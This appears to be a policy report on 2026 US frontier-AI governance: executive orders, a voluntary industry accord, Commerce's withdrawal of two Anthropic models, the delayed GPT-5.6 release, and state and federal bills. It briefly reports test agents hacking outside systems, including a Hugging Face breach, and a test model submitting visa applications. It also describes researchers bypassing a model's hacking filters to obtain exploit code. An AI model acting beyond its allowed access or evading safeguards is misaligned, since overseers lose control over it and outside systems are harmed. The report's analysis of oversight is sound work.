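Two of the measures reach beyond government. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate their searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Such organizations are slow to repair old systems, so this measure addresses a real weakness. Participation is voluntary for them and for the companies,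 and the order provides no new money. The budget office was only to look for existing grants that could pay for using AI to find flaws.

#### Who decides which models count

Section 3(a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days, or until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Read strictly, the clause lets the director set the threshold but does not say who applies it to a particular model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) interpreted it as also giving the NSA the final say on designation, which seems the natural reading.

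Unlike Biden's threshold, this one measures a dangerous ability directly, so it would cover a small model that has the ability but not a huge one that lacks it. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass or fail them. But this threshold is harder to check than Biden's. A developer cannot work out alone whether the order covers its model, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats competing companies alike. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials.

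#### Access before release to trusted partners

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

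Many reports shortened this to 30 days before release, which readers will take to mean public release. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, for example, described access "for 30 days prior to release of the models". The difference can be months. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to banks and power companies on September 1 and to the public on December 1. The government's access could begin on August 2, four months before the public gets the model. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and the public's. If a developer released a model directly to the public, the clause would provide no date from which to count back.

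The choice of partners may matter commercially as much as the testing does. A bank that gets a powerful model months before its competitors do can be first to repair its systems and learn to use the model. The order leaves the criteria for choosing partners to the framework.

#### The ban on reading the order as licensing

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Preclearance, which Hassett's comparison with drugs implied, means that a company must get approval before it acts. The clause rules out reading section 3 that way, so the order goes no further than voluntary pre-release testing. A developer that refused to take part would face no penalty under the order.

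Skadden told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the order imposes no licensing or preclearance requirements. Arnold & Porter, in the title of its note, called the order a shift towards hands-on oversight. Both descriptions are accurate, because the order left developers' legal duties unchanged but gave the government a standing procedure for examining their models. An intelligence agency leads that procedure and uses its own secret measure of danger.

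#### What changed from the May draft

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compared the signed order with the draft Trump rejected on May 21, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access before release to other partners. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30.

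Cutting the period from ninety days to thirty weakened the order, though less than it might appear, because both were upper limits in a voluntary scheme. Thirty days is probably enough to run a set of hacking tests. Ninety would have been more useful for repairs, since security researchers commonly give a software company about that long to fix a flaw before they publish it.

The other notable difference BGR identified was the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult. The secretary takes part through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, and this gives CAISI's civilian testers a way to contribute to the framework.

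It is unclear from the accounts whether the ban on licensing was new. The Washington Times contrasted the signed version's explicit ban with the draft's voluntary prescreening, which suggests that the ban was added late, but BGR did not list the ban among the notable differences between the two versions. Either way, the White House had already described the draft's testing as voluntary, so the withdrawn draft was not the drug-style regime that Hassett's remark had suggested.

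### The directive on AI for national security

Also in June, Trump signed a directive on AI in the national security agencies. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), listed the administration's other achievements in AI. One was a set of agreements that the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had announced in May with eight AI companies. The companies will run their systems on the department's classified networks.

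The directive can affect developers only indirectly, for instance through government contracts, so it does not move the industry as a whole along the list of degrees of control. But it reveals a conflict of interest within the government. Its security agencies are supposed to judge which models are too dangerous for early release, and they also want the most capable models for themselves as soon as possible. That could make them better testers, because they will know the models well, but it could also make them reluctant to recommend anything that slows the companies down.

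### Trump's September posts

On September 14, after AI company leaders had publicly warned about the dangers of AI and called for restraint, Trump attacked the idea of AI safety on social media. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and listed them among other "hoaxes", including climate change and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump also phoned in to a technology conference in Los Angeles and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Trump questioned why chief executives would ask for rules that could cripple their companies, and he argued that any slowdown would waste the American lead over China.

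These posts are good evidence that the president had not come to believe in the danger. They are weaker evidence about policy, because Trump did not withdraw the June order, and two weeks later he signed a safety document with some of the same executives.

Trump wrote in one post that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which may explain how he could do both. That is an argument against laws, which would bind him as well as the companies, but not against his own officials holding back a particular model. The June order fits this view, since it leaves the decisions to officials who answer to him and gives Congress and the courts no part in them.

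### The Accord of September 29

Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) set out the four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

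- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
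- An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The June order deals with finished models on their way to release. It leaves out tests inside the companies, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did most of their damage. To address that problem, the companies promise in the Accord to monitor models during training and to stop them from hacking outside systems. If they keep that promise, the Accord could prevent more harm of the kind seen so far than a month of government testing would.

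The four layers resemble the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an independent audit committee on the board. Congress wrote much of that system into law after the Enron accounting scandal. A public body inspects the audit firms, auditors work from detailed accounting standards, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord has the same structure without the legal backing or detailed standards. It sets no penalties, gives no agency the job of checking compliance and lets each company choose its own auditor.

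That last freedom could matter a good deal. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on terms that let Anthropic veto publication. None of the four commitments would stop a company from insisting on similar terms, or an auditor from accepting them.

Existing law might allow a little enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a developer that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it, but not against one that openly abandoned the Accord, because the case would depend on the false claim.

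The signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the reference vague, and it doesn't commit anyone to propose a bill. But if legislation follows, the six companies can hardly argue that duties they have already accepted are unworkable.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution and was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance spoke the same day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks said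 the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, called the Accord only "a start".

The closest precedent for the Accord is Biden's set of pledges from July 2023. Four of the Accord's six signers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also signed those pledges, while Nvidia and xAI are new. Amazon and Microsoft took part in 2023 but did not sign the Accord. The Accord is more specific than the earlier pledges about audits and boards but less specific about testing before release. Neither has legal force. An executive order with a binding duty followed the 2023 pledges within about three months, but nothing comparable had followed the Accord by early December 2026.

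On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left the existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*, so it does not affect what developers must do.

### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced a task force to follow up the Accord. The government calls it the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as two of its leaders. The director, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. He once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may help explain why the approach relies so heavily on auditors. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael,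 and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

The task force took its first "action" before it had formally met. Its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents or inadequate efforts to correct them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the action was a response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

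In January 2025 the administration abolished a legal duty to report to the government, yet by October 2026 it was demanding reports without one. Biden wanted to know about training runs and test results, while the task force wants to know about accidents, which no federal AI rule obliges developers to report. The leaders did not explain what they would do to a company that failed to report an accident, although after June every developer knew that the Commerce Department could take a model off the market.

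At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would build a system for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

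The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies and agreed on a schedule. Stan (2026) listed the terms in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then, which is a weaker commitment than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes that wording from the White House statement.

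The dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor, but they don't make it more enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding" even with the schedule attached. The sequence is also awkward, since companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors are supposed to check are due. As Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

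By December 2026, the written policy was therefore roughly the same as Biden's before October 2023. It relied mainly on company pledges, but its offer of government testing was more developed.

| Date | Text | Degree of control over developers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Biden's company commitments | Voluntary pledge | None |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Binding duty to report | Defense Production Act penalties, until revocation in January 2025 |
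| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | None | None |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Voluntary pre-release testing | None |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | None | Lawsuits and funding threats against states |
| March 2026 | Legislative framework | None unless Congress acts | None |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary pre-release testing | None against developers |
| June 2026 | National security directive on AI | None on the industry as a whole | Contract terms, for companies that sell to the government |
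| September 29, 2026 | The Accord | Voluntary pledge | None |
| December 3, 2026 | Schedule for the Accord | Voluntary pledge with dates | None |

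## What the government did: testing and holding back models in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration went further than any of its written policies. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back a model. Trump's executive order of June 2 required neither step.

### Testing at CAISI

Most government testing has been less dramatic and appears to be voluntary. On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies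 can take part, and the agreements allow classified tests.

That is good access, but the announcement doesn't give CAISI the power to delay a release, and CAISI has little money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a bigger CAISI, put the center's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. The institute estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for roughly 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but prepared that request before Mythos Preview came out. The institute estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Kratsios, the White House science chief, told a House hearing in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

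CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days before the administration reportedly pushed him out (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. By one count, his was the third departure in about a year (Straight Arrow News, *Third AI leader out in a year*).

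Outsiders can no longer see much of the center's work either. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). His letter was mostly about competition with China, but the pause also affects accountability at home, because if the government acts against a model based on its own tests, nobody outside can check whether the results justified the action.

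### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but taking part in this voluntary testing did not protect Anthropic from what followed.

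Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and builds its own models, found a way around Fable's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official, quoted in Axios, who said the administration also tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

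At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a license before it could give any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and reported on it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026).

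Officials gave different reasons elsewhere. The administration said it feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards. The official Axios quoted said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that the official explanation kept changing before settling on access by SK Telecom, a South Korean company. These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a filter or drop a foreign partner, but it could do little to speed up the government's security improvements.

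The evidence for an emergency was weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model already on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but several of the models it named belonged to other companies, and outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

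Lutnick's letter left out a better argument for the order. Fable's filters restricted public access to a model that Anthropic considered better at hacking than almost any human expert. One harmless bypass might mean that a harmful one would soon follow. That risk would justify a short pause to look for other bypasses, though as a precaution rather than a response to demonstrated harm.

### The legal basis

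Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

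The law firm Mayer Brown found this use of export controls unprecedented in several ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying roughly the opposite about cloud software. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still pending in Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Lutnick also used a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners. Mayer Brown did accept that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

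A court might well have rejected at least one of these steps, but none ruled on them. Legion LegalTech, a software company with staff in Canada that used Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once the models were available again (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The Commerce Department can therefore still apply its broad reading of the law to the next model.

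### The terms on which access returned

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

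Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If this is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

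The company also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would report serious bypasses quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* described such promises as conditions of Fable's return, while Anthropic presented them partly as a continuation of work it was already doing.

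Anthropic's promise of early access would also cover a model that was dangerous in biology, which the June order did not. So the government obtained wider testing from one company than it had asked of the industry, while that company's best product was off the market.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The White House took a gentler approach with OpenAI. Two of its offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

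A source told Axios that the request reflected the model's "Mythos-like" ability, not a stricter approach in general. OpenAI's own tests give this some support. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the flagship version was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software. But the model fell short of the level OpenAI calls "critical" because it found weaknesses in the Chromium and Firefox browsers without turning them into a complete attack.

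The limited preview began on June 26. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report in The Information that Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI publicly described a milder process, in which it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. About 20 organizations, which OpenAI did not name, had access at the start, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

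OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, thirteen days later. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after working with the administration, and he praised the government's technical skill (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). He did not list the changes, which may have made the model much safer or may have been small adjustments that OpenAI would have made anyway during a preview.

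This episode fits the June order better than the Anthropic letter does, because the order allows the government to help choose a developer's early partners. But the order sets no waiting period for the public. The White House asked for one anyway, before it had built the voluntary framework meant for such requests. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

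It is unclear whether the government handled GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 in the same way. Google's agreement with CAISI and Anthropic's June promises make early testing of their models likely. But neither commits the company to wait for approval, so early testing alone would not show that the customer-by-customer system had continued.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government power over AI companies had already grown in February, when the Defense Department effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute had little to do with dangerous releases. The department labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", a term that normally refers to the danger of an adversary sabotaging military systems.

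Anthropic is fighting the decision in federal courts in Washington and California, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. The department has been winding down its use of Anthropic's models, but other agencies have not. The Cognitive Revolution noted that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, kept its own contract and reportedly respected the limits that had started the dispute. The agency was also using Mythos Preview in April, when only about 40 organizations had access (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). It is hard to believe the government saw Anthropic as a serious security threat while its main electronic intelligence agency relied on the company's most sensitive product.

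In this case the government punished a company for keeping restrictions on its model, so this use of state power over an AI firm counts as a move away from safety regulation.

The dispute also makes the June letter harder to interpret. Transformer could not tell whether the motive was safety or a wish to crush a company the administration disliked. The best evidence that capability mattered is the treatment of OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the government but still had to hold back a model of similar strength. Anthropic's harsher treatment may reflect its refusal of the earlier request, the administration's hostility, or both.

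### Licensing without a statute

Ball thinks the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models in all but name. He predicted this when Trump signed the June order, and he argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the withdrawal of Fable and the delay of GPT-5.6 had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a license. Ball had an interest in the subject because he was about to join OpenAI, but people without that interest said similar things. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

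The administration says participation is voluntary, and the text of the June order supports this. But at a House hearing in July, Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the order (S&P Global (2026)).

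Ball is therefore right about the pressure on companies whose models match Mythos at hacking. When OpenAI received its request, it knew that Anthropic had turned one down and soon received an order. But "licensing" overstates what the industry as a whole faces. Meta and SpaceX's AI business both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, apparently without similar delays. The restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic were ad hoc, backed by a credible threat of more. No law required OpenAI to wait, and Anthropic needed a license only because of a letter that Commerce withdrew after 18 days.

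David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected for a different reason. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to pursue a pro-innovation strategy and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Whether he is right depends largely on how close China is, but his complaint is good evidence that policy had changed, because he had helped make the earlier policy. Lutnick's record shows the same change. When he renamed CAISI in 2025, he complained that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security", but a year later he cited national security to take an American company's best models off the market.

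But the administration still did not favor general rules. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, yet he told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials have become more willing to intervene but remain reluctant to set binding rules in advance for themselves or the industry.

### What ad hoc restriction gains and loses

The main advantage of Lutnick's letter was speed. He acted three days after the models' release, whereas an ordinary rule takes months and a statute often takes years. If Fable's safeguards had collapsed, waiting months would have been too long. Kessler's bureau also skipped the formal consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments that it would hold for a license application, because the procedure for private letters does not require it.

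Skipping that step also removed a chance to notice that the letter fit the problem poorly. Even if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, a restriction on foreigners would have left an American criminal free to use Fable. In practice, the shutdown also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws. A few more days of discussion might have produced an order aimed at the bypass.

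The loss of predictability is probably larger. Companies had no published standard to meet in June, and the voluntary framework was still missing in October. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Foreign customers have learned that they can suddenly lose access to an American model. The Japanese company Sakana soon advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls, and Lawfare judged that the damage to trust abroad would be hard to repair.

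The government also treated companies unequally. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request and a short delay. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but without published criteria nobody can tell whether it was favoritism. Customers faced the same problem. A bank on the approved list could use the strongest available model to search its systems for flaws, while a rival off the list had to wait, with no known way to appeal.

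Courts offer little protection against restrictions this short. Legion's lawsuit lasted about a week before the government lifted the restriction that prompted it. OpenAI's delay was even harder to challenge because the company had agreed to it, so there was no order for a judge to cancel. A government that relies on requests and brief private letters can affect the release of many models without having to defend its legal theory.

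Commerce could have kept much of the speed with fewer drawbacks. Mayer Brown pointed out that the export rules already have a temporary category for new technologies that the ordinary lists do not cover. Commerce could use it to publish a technical threshold, applying to every developer, at which a model becomes a concern. Companies would then know in advance which models were likely to raise concerns, and a court would have a public rule to review. The threshold would not settle whether remote access counts as an export.

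## Congress, the states, opinion polls and the 2026 midterms

The Commerce Department could improvise in June 2026 partly because Congress had never decided when the government may restrict an AI model or what duties developers have to the public. By early December Congress still had not decided, although its members had written at least eight bills and drafts on frontier AI. Three states had by then imposed binding duties on frontier developers, and in November voters had given Democrats control of both chambers of Congress.

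### Attempts to displace state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

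The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. The moratorium would also have blocked many kinds of state law, including protections for children and musicians, so the vote is weak evidence of whether senators wanted safety duties for frontier developers. Senators voted nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they can't have been reacting to its hacking ability.

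Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, this time by attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed his order against state AI laws a few days later.

The next attempt to preempt state AI laws offered federal duties in exchange. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The main federal duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

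Few of the interested groups liked this trade. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that having no bill would be better.

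Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in July, when they introduced the frontier part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents, but would still let them regulate most other things. The change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

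The July bill was worse for the states in one respect. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill's preemption of state law would start at once and had no end date. Large developers would have had a year to publish their safety frameworks, so there might have been up to a year when neither the states nor the federal government could require one.

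By December the leading proposals had dropped the idea of preempting stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three most serious frontier bills then before Congress and found that none would do so. It called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift is certainly large for Trahan, who had defended preemption all summer. But only one Republican had put her name to any of the three bills, and the White House had not withdrawn its March request for a single national standard.

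### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and secure their models' weights, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from these larger developers for a violation.

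New York's RAISE Act, in the form Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to in December 2025, is similar. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident, raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, groups the three laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. DLA Piper found that only Illinois requires third-party audits.

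So the industry was without binding rules only briefly after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California and could not practically avoid the state's law. They also face similar demands abroad. METR notes that the European Union's AI Act generally binds any company that trains a model with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and deploys it in the EU.

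The state laws are modest, though. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did had become law. In 2024, for instance, Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A law that copies existing practice puts little burden on companies and adds little safety at first. Its main value is that a company can't quietly drop the practice when a competitor gets ahead.

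SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The legislators seem to have been thinking of disasters or clear steps towards them, and the incidents of 2026 were smaller and more unusual.

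The most concrete federal challenge to these laws has come from Congress. Trahan's own summary of the July bill lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Trump's December 2025 order threatens lawsuits, but SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with. The Justice Department could instead argue that a state is burdening interstate commerce, but that is harder to prove when a law treats local and out-of-state companies alike.

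### The federal bills

| Bill | Main duty or power | Enforcer | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan, June) | Large developers publish safety frameworks | CAISI, with federal and state attorneys general | Sponsors moved its frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July) | Frameworks, incident reports, audits and outside verification | A new Commerce under secretary, with federal and state attorneys general | Went to two House committees; Trahan later revised it without Obernolte |
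| Hawley–Blumenthal | Government tests of advanced AI | Energy Department | No floor vote by mid-September |
| Lieu–Moran | Powerful models must have a "kill switch" | Department of Homeland Security, which could order shutdowns | No floor vote by mid-September |
| Thune–Klobuchar | Unpublished | Unpublished | Still in negotiation in mid-September |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, November) | Models must meet federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
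| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before release | Commerce Department | New in the Senate |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these bills. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its three tiers of developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, and taken in more than $50 million, has to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A company with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge continuously whether its precautions are good enough. Violations cost up to $1 million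 a day.

Counting spending improved on the June draft, which, like SB 53, counted only revenue and would have missed a well-funded lab that trains huge models but sells little. The 10^26 threshold is a weaker part of the design because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the under secretary raise it but not lower it, so the regulator could not adjust as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

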